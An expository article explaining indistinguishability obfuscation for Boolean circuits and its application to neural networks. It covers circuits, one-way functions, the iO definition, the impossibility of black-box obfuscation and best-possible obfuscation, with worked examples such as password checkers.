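# Indistinguishability obfuscation for Boolean circuits and its use on neural networks

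## Circuits, neural networks and computational hardness

Program obfuscation rewrites a computer program into a form that does the same job but resists attempts to work out how. Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, is the version that cryptographers have studied most since 2013. It rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two equally large programs that compute the same function. Cryptographers define iO for Boolean circuits, a simple way of representing programs. To apply it to a neural network, one converts the network into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The guarantee covers only efficient attackers, so understanding iO for neural networks requires an exact definition of "efficient" as well as some familiarity with circuits and networks.

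### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit takes a fixed number of input bits, each 0 or 1, and sends them along wires through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its input. Wires never loop back. For example, the circuit (NOT a) OR (NOT b) puts each of the input bits a and b through a NOT gate and feeds both results into an OR gate. It outputs 0 only when a and b are both 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, so this circuit has size 3.

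The circuit (NOT a) OR (NOT b) has three gates, and NOT (a AND b) gives the same answers with two. Circuits that agree on every possible input are functionally equivalent, which can be checked here by trying all four inputs. Adding a redundant gate to the second circuit, as in NOT (a AND (b AND b)), increases its size to three without changing its function. The two circuits now have the same size and function but different diagrams, and the definition of iO concerns pairs like this.

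Every function from n bits to one bit can be computed by a circuit built from its truth table, which lists the output for each of the 2^n inputs. For each input whose output is 1, a chain of AND gates, with NOT gates on the bits that should be 0, gives 1 on that input alone. OR gates then join the chains. This construction takes about n × 2^n gates at worst, which is about 21 million for 20 input bits and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. A function with several output bits needs one such circuit per output bit.

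Programs that run quickly have far smaller circuits. A processor is a circuit that repeats one step at every clock tick, so a program that always halts within T steps can be converted into T copies of that step in sequence, each passing the contents of memory to the next. Loops are unrolled, and where the program would choose between two branches, the circuit computes both and selects one result. The circuit does more work than the program, which can look up one entry in a large table and ignore the rest, while the circuit has to wire in the whole table. Even so, the circuit's size grows only as a fixed power of the program's running time. The main restriction is that a circuit's input length is fixed, so a program that accepts texts of any length corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each length.

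### Neural networks and access to their weights

A neural network is also a function, from numbers to numbers. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for "rectified linear unit") each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result by 0. In symbols, it computes max(0, weighted sum plus constant). A network with one input x and two such units might compute

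y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

For x = −2, 0.4 and 3, the function outputs 0, 0.4 and 1. Its graph is flat below 0, rises between 0 and 1, and is flat above 1. Large networks chain many layers of units, and training adjusts their weights in small steps until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Language models also use other operations, but they can still be converted to circuits because a computer carries out every operation on finite strings of bits.

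How much an outsider can learn about a network depends on the kind of access they have. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box or query access, which reveals only inputs and outputs, from white-box access, which reveals the architecture and all the weights. White-box access includes query access, since anyone who has it can run the network on any input. They can also read the values inside the network as it runs, calculate how changing a given weight would affect the output, and train the network further for another purpose.

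In the small network above, replacing the first unit by max(0, 2x) and halving that unit's weight in the output leaves the function unchanged. No number of queries could therefore reveal the change, although someone with the weights would see it immediately.

### Efficient attackers and negligible advantages

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input length. Cryptographers measure running time against a security parameter, λ, which sets how hard a scheme should be to break and is often the length of a secret key in bits. Suppose the legitimate user's work grows as λ^3 and an attacker can do no better than try all 2^λ keys. At λ = 128, the user performs about two million steps, while the attacker has about 3.4 × 10^38 keys to try, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion trials a second. Doubling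 λ multiplies the user's work by eight and squares the number of keys.

An attacker can also succeed by luck, so definitions allow a small chance of success. A function of λ is negligible if it eventually shrinks below one over any polynomial in λ. For example, 2^(−λ) is negligible but 1/λ^10 is not, even though it is already below one in a billion trillion at λ = 128. Definitions use this threshold because attackers can try repeatedly. An attacker who succeeds with probability 1/λ^10 can try λ^10 times, still in polynomial time, and expect to succeed once, whereas a negligible chance stays negligible after any polynomial number of attempts.

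With these pieces one can say what it means for two things to look alike. Let X and Y be two ways of producing random strings, both depending on λ. A distinguisher D is an algorithm that receives one string and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is

Adv(D) = | Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1] |.

X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if this quantity is negligible for every polynomial-time D, including algorithms that flip coins.

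Suppose Y produces perfectly random strings and X is a faulty device that produces strings whose first bit is 1 with probability 0.53. The distinguisher that outputs the first bit has advantage 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03. If someone tosses a fair coin to choose between X and Y and hands over one string, this distinguisher identifies the source 51.5% of the time. But a few thousand strings from the same source would be enough to identify it almost certainly. With an advantage of 2^(−128), the same approach would need about 2^256 strings.

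### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to invert. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute f(x), but any polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input, whether x or another, that f maps to the same value. The standard candidate is multiplication of large primes. Multiplying 1009 by 2003 to get 2,021,027 is faster than recovering the two factors from the product. The gap becomes enormous for primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a polynomial-time factoring method for ordinary computers.

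A pseudorandom generator, or PRG, stretches a short random seed into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from a truly random one. A generator that turns 128 bits into 256 has only 2^128 seeds, so it can produce at most one in every 2^128 of the possible 256-bit strings. An attacker with unlimited time could try every seed and recognise the generator's outputs almost without error, so the two distributions are statistically far apart. The generator is useful only because telling them apart takes too long.

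One-way functions exist if and only if PRGs exist. A PRG that doubles the length of its seed is itself a one-way function, because an efficient method for inverting it could also be used to distinguish its output from random strings. The test would run the method on a string and check whether the seed it returns reproduces that string. A truly random string almost never has such a seed. In the other direction, cryptographers know how to build a PRG from any one-way function, though the general construction is slow.

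### Why the hardness remains an assumption

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although there are concrete candidates, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume their existence in their theorem. Nearly all of cryptography depends on some problem being hard. The few exceptions include encryption with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

The obstacle is that a proof would also settle P versus NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which such algorithms can check a proposed solution. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 friendships. Nobody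 knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group.

If P equalled NP, no function would be one-way. Given f(x), an attacker could ask whether any input that produces f(x) begins with 0, fix the first bit according to the answer, and repeat this for each remaining bit until the input was complete. Each question belongs to NP, so the attacker could answer each one quickly. A proof that one-way functions exist would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

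Experts disagree about whether such a proof is near. Fortnow writes on Computational Complexity that he does not expect to see one in his lifetime, by human or machine. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, now feels that it is "not far". He was writing in November 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the problem. That result concerns circuits whose gates add and multiply instead of applying AND, OR and NOT. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent, a particular polynomial, needs more than polynomially many such gates. But algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), and the proof supplies no technique for handling the full power of computation. Fortnow's argument is more specific than Aaronson's,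 which is based on the pace of recent results, a pace that has surprised nearly everyone.

A proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough for cryptography. It would show that every efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, whereas a one-way function must be hard for every efficient algorithm to invert on nearly all random inputs. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards institute NIST, who expects that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. An algorithm that breaks it in polynomial time might still be too slow to run.

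A recent and extreme example of that gap between theory and practice involves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each an OR of three variables or their negations. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above 0. Researchers derived many hardness results from it. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false with a new algorithm. Its running time still exceeds every polynomial but eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any c above 0, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could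 store an input large enough for the algorithm to run faster than that.

Other failures have come closer to working systems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production. On 2 December, three US government bodies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat to it. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) added that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The public does not know which standards are affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic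 cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government will say whether the discoveries only weaken the mathematical assumptions or defeat them.

Without proofs, cryptographers come to trust an assumption because skilled people have tried for a long time to break it and failed. Their failure is evidence that the problem is hard, but it also reflects the attackers' abilities, which have recently improved. An assumption that has survived for decades usually deserves more confidence than one proposed last year. This matters for iO, which needs stronger assumptions than ordinary encryption does.

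### A program that runs and keeps its secrets

Encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but it does not protect a program from the person who runs it. An ordinary computer must decrypt the program before running it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. The goal of obfuscation is to let people run a program without being able to understand it. For instance, a customer could use software that contains a secret key without being able to extract the key.

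A company with a trained neural network can keep it on its own servers and answer queries, but then customers must send it their data. It can also release the weights, but then it gives up control of everything in them. Obfuscation would let the company give customers a working network whose weights are unintelligible. Kalavasis and colleagues give two reasons why a company might want this. The first is to protect trade secrets, because a competitor with white-box access may be able to reverse-engineer the methods behind the model. The second is to protect the training data, because earlier research, which they date to 2017, had shown that a model's parameters can reveal part of it. A hospital that published the weights of a diagnostic network could therefore expose parts of its patients' records.

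## The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation

Cryptographers need a precise definition of "unintelligible" to prove anything about obfuscation. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues showed in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2012, first presented in 2001) that black-box obfuscation, where the obfuscated program reveals nothing beyond its answers to queries, is impossible in general. They proposed a weaker requirement, indistinguishability obfuscation, which compares circuits in pairs.

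*Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) gives the modern definition. An indistinguishability obfuscator, iO, is a randomised algorithm that takes a security parameter λ and a circuit C and outputs another circuit. It runs in time polynomial in λ and the size of C, and it satisfies two conditions.

The first is completeness. For every λ, every circuit C and every input x,

Pr[C′(x) = C(x)] = 1, where C′ is the output of iO(λ, C).

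The second is indistinguishability. Take a pair of circuits C₀ and C₁ for each value of λ, with sizes that grow at most polynomially in λ. Suppose that the circuits in each pair have the same size, the same number of input bits and the same number of output bits, and that C₀(x) = C₁(x) for every x. Then for every polynomial-time distinguisher D,

| Pr[D(iO(λ, C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(λ, C₁)) = 1] |

is negligible in λ.

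We can describe the second condition as a game. A referee picks C₀ or C₁ by a fair coin toss, obfuscates it and gives the result to an attacker, who already has both original circuits and knows how iO works. The attacker wins by identifying the circuit that the referee picked. Random guessing wins half the time, and the condition is that no efficient attacker does more than negligibly better.

The time limit on iO rules out the trivial solution of printing the circuit's truth table, which is identical for all functionally equivalent circuits and so doesn't reveal which one it came from. The table has 2^n rows for n input bits, too many for a polynomial-time obfuscator to write. Such an obfuscator's output is at most polynomially larger than its input. For circuits with as many output bits as input bits, Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2024) proved that an efficient obfuscator must add on the order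 of s/log s gates to circuits of size s, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP. For a million gates, that is about 50,000 extra gates, up to a constant factor.

Completeness requires the obfuscated circuit to give the same output as the original circuit on every input, whatever randomness the obfuscator used. Some slightly looser versions, such as the one in *On Extractability Obfuscation* by Boyle, Chung and Pass, allow a negligible probability of a wrong output on any given input.

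### Two circuits for one function

Consider the circuits

A = (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3)

B = x1 AND (x2 OR x3).

A has three gates and B has two. Replacing x3 in B by (x3 AND x3) adds a gate without changing any output, and gives

B′ = x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x3)).

A and B′ have the same size, and the table shows that they agree on all eight inputs.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 AND x2 | x1 AND x3 | Output of A | x2 OR (x3 AND x3) | Output of B′ |
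|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If someone publishes an obfuscated version of one of these two circuits, an observer can run it on all eight inputs and recover the whole output column. The column shows that the output is 0 whenever x1 is 0, and that swapping x2 and x3 does not change the output. The definition does not require the obfuscator to hide these facts, because they are properties of the function. It does not require hiding the original circuit's size either.

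The observer cannot work out whether the author wrote A or B′, or learn any detail on which the two differ, such as whether the last gate was an AND or an OR, whether x1 fed one gate or two, or whether the circuit contained a redundant gate. An observer who was 70% confident beforehand that the author wrote A should still be about 70% confident after studying the obfuscated circuit. The same applies to any other three-gate circuit with this truth table.

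The example also shows why the modern definition has a separate security parameter λ. Barak and colleagues used the circuit's size as the security parameter to keep the notation simple. In their version, the attacker's advantage against A and B′ is at most α(3) for some negligible function α. But α(3) could be anything, because "negligible" only restricts how a function behaves as its argument grows. With a separate λ, the circuit can stay at three gates while λ is increased to strengthen security, though the obfuscated circuit will then have far more than three gates.

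### Equal sizes and padding

Without the equal-size condition, iO would also have to hide how large the original circuit was. For example, a ten-gate circuit and a million-gate circuit might compute the same function. The obfuscator runs only briefly on the ten-gate circuit, so its output is short. Its output for the million-gate circuit would have to be just as short, because an attacker could otherwise tell the two apart by length. The obfuscator would therefore have to compress every circuit to a size determined by its smallest equivalent, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this for all circuits.

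Padding avoids the problem by making the smaller circuit larger. Barak and colleagues write Pad_k(C) for a circuit C with enough trivial gates added to bring it to size k. The extra gates can be obvious. In the example, anyone could spot (x3 AND x3) in B′, but that doesn't help them distinguish B′ from A after obfuscation. Someone who wants to conceal which of several designs they used pads each one to the size of the largest before obfuscating. This is less efficient, because the obfuscator has to process the padding too. In the 2001 version of the definition, padding also increases security, because the circuit's size serves as the security parameter.

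### Checking whether two circuits are equivalent

Comparing A and B′ required checking only eight rows. Two circuits with 64 input bits have about 1.8 × 10^19 rows, which would take about 585 years to compare at a billion rows a second. No known method is much faster in every case, and there is strong reason to doubt that one exists, because deciding whether two Boolean circuits are functionally equivalent is coNP-complete. The class coNP, the counterpart of NP, consists of the yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proof that the answer is no. "Complete" means that an efficient method for this problem would yield efficient methods for every problem in the class.

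Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, gives a short argument that deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a single input on which the circuits differ proves that they are not equivalent, and anyone can check that input by running both. It is coNP-hard because a circuit C is equivalent to a circuit that always outputs 0 exactly when no input makes C output 1. A polynomial-time equivalence checker would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and P would equal NP. Running a circuit on one given input takes only polynomial time. *Evaluation problems for the Thompson group and the Brin-Thompson group* (2021) states that, unless P = NP, no efficient translation turns questions about equivalence into questions about a circuit's output on a single input.

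Particular pairs can still be easy to check for equivalence. Chip designers routinely use software to do this, and a single application of the distributive law turns A into B. Jordan points out that a small set of local rules like this one can turn any logical formula into any equivalent one. But if NP and coNP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, some equivalent pairs can't be connected by a polynomial number of such steps.

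The security of iO therefore depends on a condition that nobody can check efficiently in general. Obfuscating a circuit does not require checking this condition, since iO takes only one circuit at a time. The difficulty arises when someone wants to claim that two particular circuits are indistinguishable after obfuscation, or that they have broken an obfuscator. In the game above, a referee can easily see whether the attacker named the right circuit, but may be unable to tell whether the two circuits the attacker chose were equivalent.

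### Why the obfuscator needs randomness

A deterministic obfuscator would always turn a given circuit into the same result, so the attacker in the game could obfuscate both originals and see which result matched the referee's. To prevent this, the obfuscator would have to turn all functionally equivalent circuits of a given size into the same circuit, called a canonical form.

Jain and colleagues illustrate the idea with polynomials. The expression (x + y)^16 − (x − y)^16 equals a sum of eight terms that begins 32x^15y + 1120x^13y^3, though the two look nothing alike. Expanding any polynomial and listing its terms in a fixed order removes all information about how it was originally written. But the expanded form of a polynomial in n variables can be exponentially longer than the original expression.

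A canonical form for Boolean circuits would be a perfect obfuscation, but an efficient way to compute it would also make equivalence easy to check. One could convert two circuits and compare the results, which would be identical if the circuits were equivalent and, by completeness, different if they were not. So no polynomial-time algorithm can compute a canonical form unless P = NP, although an obfuscator with unlimited time could.

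The obfuscator avoids this problem by using coin tosses to turn each circuit into one of an enormous number of possible circuits. Only the resulting distributions have to look alike. Jain and colleagues call this a "pseudocanonical form", by analogy with pseudorandom generators. The obfuscator needs many coin tosses, because with only 20 there would be at most 1,048,576 possible results for each circuit, and an attacker could generate them all and look for the obfuscated circuit among them. The coin tosses happen only while the obfuscator is running, and the circuit it produces is an ordinary deterministic one.

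### Circuits that differ on a single input

If C₀ and C₁ disagree on even one of their 2^n possible inputs, x*, the definition guarantees nothing about them. It could not guarantee indistinguishability, because completeness forces the obfuscated circuits to disagree on x* as well. An attacker who knows x* can therefore win the game every time by running the obfuscated circuit on it.

An attacker who does not know x* is in a weaker position. Boyle and colleagues proved that if two circuits differ on only polynomially many inputs, anyone who can tell their obfuscations apart can also find an input on which they differ. The proof uses binary search. Suppose C₀ and C₁ differ only on one unknown 128-bit input x*, and let M be a circuit that behaves like C₀ on inputs beginning with 0 and like C₁ on inputs beginning with 1. If x* begins with 0, M is equivalent to C₀; otherwise it is equivalent to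 C₁. After padding, iO makes the obfuscation of M indistinguishable from that of the equivalent circuit, so an attacker who can tell obfuscations of C₀ and C₁ apart can also tell M's from the other circuit's. Testing the attacker on many obfuscations of each pair shows which case holds, and therefore the first bit of x*. Repeating the process for another 127 rounds reveals the remaining bits.

For example, let f be a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same value. Let C₀ always output 0, and let C₁ store y = f(p) for a random secret p and output 1 on input x only when f(x) = y. The circuits differ only on input p, and finding p requires inverting f. Their obfuscations are therefore indistinguishable even though they compute different functions. Boyle and colleagues left open whether a similar result holds for circuits that differ on more than polynomially many inputs.

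The attacker who does know x* also makes it harder to prove that an obfuscator is secure. Such a proof usually describes an efficient procedure that would use any successful attacker to solve some problem believed to be hard. Jain and Jin, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, consider an attacker who cheats by submitting two circuits that differ only on x*. This attacker is efficient and wins easily, so if the procedure worked with it, the two together would efficiently solve the supposedly hard problem. The procedure apparently has to detect that the circuits are not equivalent, which nobody can do efficiently in general. Jain and Jin caution that this argument is informal and that turning it into a theorem runs into technical difficulties.

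All the general-purpose constructions reviewed deal with the problem by brute force, with security proofs that go through the inputs one at a time. The bound on the attacker's advantage grows with each step. For 100 input bits there are about 1.3 × 10^30 steps, so the underlying computational problem has to be hard enough to keep the bound small after that many increases. Longer inputs therefore require a stronger assumption and make the obfuscator slower. The growing bound is also an obstacle to obfuscating programs that accept inputs of any length.

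Jain and Jin avoided this for circuits whose equivalence has a short proof in propositional logic. They convert the proof into a sequence of circuits leading from C₀ to C₁, in which each circuit differs from the one before only in a functionally equivalent part with few enough gates to check exhaustively in polynomial time. The security loss then no longer depends on the input length. The method still needs an ordinary indistinguishability obfuscator for small circuits, as well as other hardness assumptions, so it extends earlier constructions of iO rather than replacing them. It suits cryptographers because they have normally written a proof when they rely on two programs being equivalent.

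### How iO differs from encryption and code scrambling

An encrypted message is useless to anyone without the key, but anyone with a copy of an obfuscated program can run it without a key. Obfuscation doesn't stop them from copying the program either. Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains in *Obfuscation* that an obfuscated program takes unencrypted inputs and gives unencrypted outputs, so obfuscation hides the code and not the data. Fully homomorphic encryption, by contrast, lets a computer run a known program on encrypted data, and the result stays encrypted until someone with the key decrypts it.

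A secure encryption scheme makes the encryptions of any two messages of equal length indistinguishable. iO cannot do the same for every pair of programs of equal size, because the recipient must be able to run the obfuscated programs and can see when their outputs differ. Its definition therefore requires indistinguishability only when the two programs also compute the same function.

Programmers have long used the word "obfuscation" for something much less exact. Commercial tools rename variables, reorder operations and insert code that does nothing, often to stop users from modifying games and other proprietary software. These tools preserve the function and run quickly, but they come with no argument that an efficient attacker cannot undo the changes. A scrambler that only added redundant gates to A and B′ would fail as soon as someone ran a program that removed those gates. Buterin notes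 that people regularly break such methods, and compares them to the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. More careful attempts have also done badly. Jain and colleagues report that attackers broke all 97 entries in a 2021 contest for heuristic obfuscation methods before it ended.

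## What the definition hides and how it is used

Black-box obfuscation, the most demanding standard, requires that the obfuscated program reveal only its answers to queries. In 1976, long before anyone had defined this standard, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested compiling a program that encrypts messages with a secret key into incomprehensible machine code and publishing the result. Anyone could then encrypt, but only the owner of the key could decrypt. Barak and colleagues give another example, in which someone who has found a faster factoring algorithm sells a program that uses it without revealing the algorithm. They also proved that no obfuscator can meet the black-box standard for every program. Diffie and Hellman's idea works with iO anyway, although cryptographers didn't see how until 2013.

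### Why black-box obfuscation is impossible

The formal definition of black-box obfuscation compares an attacker with a simulator. The attacker A holds the obfuscated circuit O(C) and outputs one bit, such as a guess at some property of C. The simulator S never sees any code. It knows the size of C, and it can submit inputs to C and read the answers. The obfuscator O is secure if for every polynomial-time A there is a polynomial-time S such that, for every circuit C,

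| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1] |

is negligible in the size of C. Here S^C means S with query access to C. Limiting the attacker to one bit makes the requirement as weak as possible. An attacker with a longer output could simply print the obfuscated program, and no simulator could match that for a function too complicated to reconstruct from queries.

The impossibility proof uses two programs built around random strings s and w, which can be 128 bits long:

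V(x) = w if x = s, and 128 zeros otherwise

T(P) = 1 if P(s) = w, and 0 otherwise.

The program V outputs w if and only if its input is s. The program T takes the code of another program P as input, runs P on s for a limited number of steps, and returns whether P output w. A third program, Z, outputs 128 zeros on every input.

Suppose an attacker receives obfuscated versions of V and T and runs the obfuscated T on the code of the obfuscated V. The obfuscated V still returns w on input s, so T outputs 1. If the attacker had received an obfuscated Z instead of V, T would output 0 unless w happened to be all zeros, which has probability 2^(−128). The attacker can therefore tell V from Z almost perfectly without understanding the code of either.

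The simulator can only send queries, so it almost certainly can't tell V from Z. V answers with zeros unless the query is s, and T answers 0 unless the submitted program returns w on s. A billion queries have a chance of about 3 in 10^30 of getting a nonzero answer. The simulator could tell V from Z by submitting V's code to T, but it doesn't have the code.

The definition concerns one obfuscated program, but this attack uses two, so Barak and colleagues combine V and T into a single program with an extra input bit that selects which one to run. The attacker fixes that bit to 0 and then to 1 to recover both programs, and runs one on the other. This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length.

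Circuits need another idea, because their input length is fixed. An obfuscated circuit is usually larger than the original, so its code may be too long for the T half to accept. Barak and colleagues replace T with a circuit that stores an encryption key and does three jobs:

1. It hands out encryptions of the bits of s.
2. Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, it returns an encryption of the gate's output.
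3. Given 128 encrypted bits, it decrypts them and reveals s if they spell w.

The attacker evaluates the obfuscated V gate by gate, starting from the encrypted bits of s and requesting the encrypted output of each gate. This produces an encryption of w, which the attacker exchanges for s. Each request is short, so the length of V's code no longer matters. Someone without the code cannot do this because they do not know V's gates, and they cannot query V on the encrypted bits because V accepts only unencrypted inputs.

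The encryption scheme in this argument requires one-way functions. But if an efficient black-box obfuscator existed, one-way functions would exist too, so the proof that no such obfuscator exists does not depend on any unproved assumption.

### Which programs the theorem covers

Barak and colleagues ruled out a general-purpose black-box obfuscator by constructing programs that defeat it. If one-way functions exist, there is a family of circuits whose original source code anyone can reconstruct from any working version, in time roughly quadratic in that version's running time. Yet someone with only query access can't even predict a certain bit of the code noticeably better than by guessing. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, may make rare errors on each input, or only has to handle very simple circuits. If factoring is hard, for instance, the family can consist of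 circuits with a constant number of layers of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, like a crude artificial neuron.

Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption schemes, signature schemes and pseudorandom functions that are secure in ordinary use, but whose keys can be recovered by anyone who has a program that runs them. Diffie and Hellman's recipe therefore fails for some encryption schemes, no matter how good the obfuscator is. Anyone who wants to publish an obfuscated encryption program needs a scheme without this weakness.

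Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and their theorem does not show that any particular everyday program is impossible to obfuscate. V, for example, is a password checker that returns a message, and cryptographers have black-box obfuscators for such checkers under various assumptions. V becomes dangerous only when the attacker also has T. This matters because real attackers often know something besides the program itself. Goldwasser and Kalai argue in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that most programs of interest are unlikely to have black-box obfuscations once the definition allows for such side information.

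Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, identify two options: a weaker guarantee for all programs, or the black-box guarantee for a restricted class. iO is the first option, and the attack with V and T does not apply to it. The combination of V and T gives a different answer from the combination of Z and T when someone selects the first half and enters s. The two combinations are therefore not functionally equivalent, and iO does not guarantee that their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable.

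### Best-possible obfuscation

iO's definition concerns pairs of programs and does not directly describe what a single obfuscated program conceals. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, proposed a definition that does. An obfuscation is best-possible if whatever an efficient observer can learn from it, an efficient observer could also learn from any other program with the same size and function. In symbols, for every efficient learner L there is an efficient simulator S such that L(O(C₁)) and S(C₂) are indistinguishable for all functionally equivalent circuits C₁ and C₂ of equal size. They proved that an efficient obfuscator meets this definition exactly when it is an indistinguishability obfuscator.

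To prove this, suppose O is an indistinguishability obfuscator, and let S obfuscate C₂ with O and run L on the result. Then S(C₂) is L(O(C₂)), which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from L(O(C₁)). For the converse, let L be the learner that outputs the obfuscated program it receives. Then O(C₁) and O(C₂) are both indistinguishable from S(C₂), and therefore from each other.

A clever method of hiding something may need a much larger program, but the original circuit can be padded to meet the equal-size condition, as the lecture notes *Program Obfuscation II* show. Suppose another obfuscator, Best, hides a property π of the circuit C, and Best(C) has at most q gates. Let Pad(C) be C padded to the size of Best(C).

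1. Pad(C) and Best(C) have the same size and function, so iO(Pad(C)) and iO(Best(C)) are indistinguishable.
2. An attacker who can work out π from iO(Pad(C)) can therefore work it out from iO(Best(C)), with at most a negligible drop in success.
3. Anyone who holds Best(C) can run iO on it. So an attacker could have worked out π from Best(C), which contradicts the supposition.

The person protecting C only runs iO on Pad(C). They don't need Best, which may not even have been invented yet. They do need enough padding to match the size of Best's output, and since they may not know that size, they have to guess generously, which makes the obfuscated circuit slower.

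A best-possible obfuscation can still be a poor one. Goldwasser and Rothblum show this with ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that read the input bits in a fixed order and branch on each one. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, and an efficient algorithm finds it from any other diagram of reasonable size. Printing the smallest diagram is therefore a perfect best-possible obfuscation if the output must be a diagram. But for a program that accepts a single password, the smallest diagram has only one accepting path, and the branches along it give the bits of the password. Any other diagram of reasonable size for the program also reveals the password, because anyone can reduce it to the smallest one.

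### A password checker and a cut-off

Circuits offer more room for hiding than decision diagrams do, and the same password checker shows how much depends on padding. For the four-bit password 1010, the circuit

(x1 AND x3) AND NOT (x2 OR x4)

has four gates, and no circuit for this function has fewer. Likewise, the smallest checker for a 128-bit password that contains at least one 0 has 128 gates. In every checker of that size, each input bit and each gate's output feeds only one gate, which makes it easy to read the password off the diagram. An obfuscator could print the password beside such a circuit and still satisfy the definition of iO, because every equivalent circuit of the same size gives it away too.

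Suppose p is a random 128-bit password and f is a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same value. A second checker stores y = f(p) instead of p and accepts x when f(x) = y. It accepts the same password as the ordinary checker but does not contain it. The programmer pads the ordinary checker to the size of the second one and obfuscates it. If an attacker could extract p from the result, they could also extract it from an obfuscated version of the second checker. But anyone who has y can build and obfuscate the second checker, so this attack would be an efficient way to invert f. The password is therefore safe, even though the programmer obfuscated a circuit that contains it and never used f.

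This argument shows only that nobody can recover the entire password. A one-way function may reveal half the bits of its input and still be hard to invert. Hiding every property of the password requires a better checker. Goldwasser and Rothblum mention several, including one by Hoeteck Wee that uses a one-way permutation with an unusually strong form of hardness. If Wee's assumption holds, iO gives the same protection to a checker padded to the size of his. Nothing protects an easily guessed password, because an attacker can run the checker on, for example, the million most common ones.

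The opposite case is a program that stores a secret 64-bit number c and reports whether its input is at least c. An observer can find c in 64 queries by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range and discarding the half that cannot contain c. An obfuscator cannot prevent this because it has to preserve the program's answers. Yet the program can still be obfuscated under the strictest black-box definition. Barak and colleagues point out that if queries are enough to reconstruct a function exactly, the obfuscator can publish the reconstruction, because the recipient learns nothing from it that they could not learn from queries.

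### Secrets that do not affect the output

Hiding which of two equivalent programs someone started from is useful because, as the password checker suggests, one program may contain a secret that the other does not. If the obfuscated versions of the two look alike, an attacker cannot extract the secret from either of them. The programmer publishes the obfuscated version of the program that contains the secret, and the other program is needed only in the proof.

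A company might sell a cheap edition of its software by disabling some features in the menus. The code for those features is still there, and a determined customer could find it. Removing it takes work and may introduce bugs. With iO, the company could leave the code in place and obfuscate the cheap edition. The result would be indistinguishable from what it would get by removing the unused code, padding the program to the same size, and then obfuscating it.

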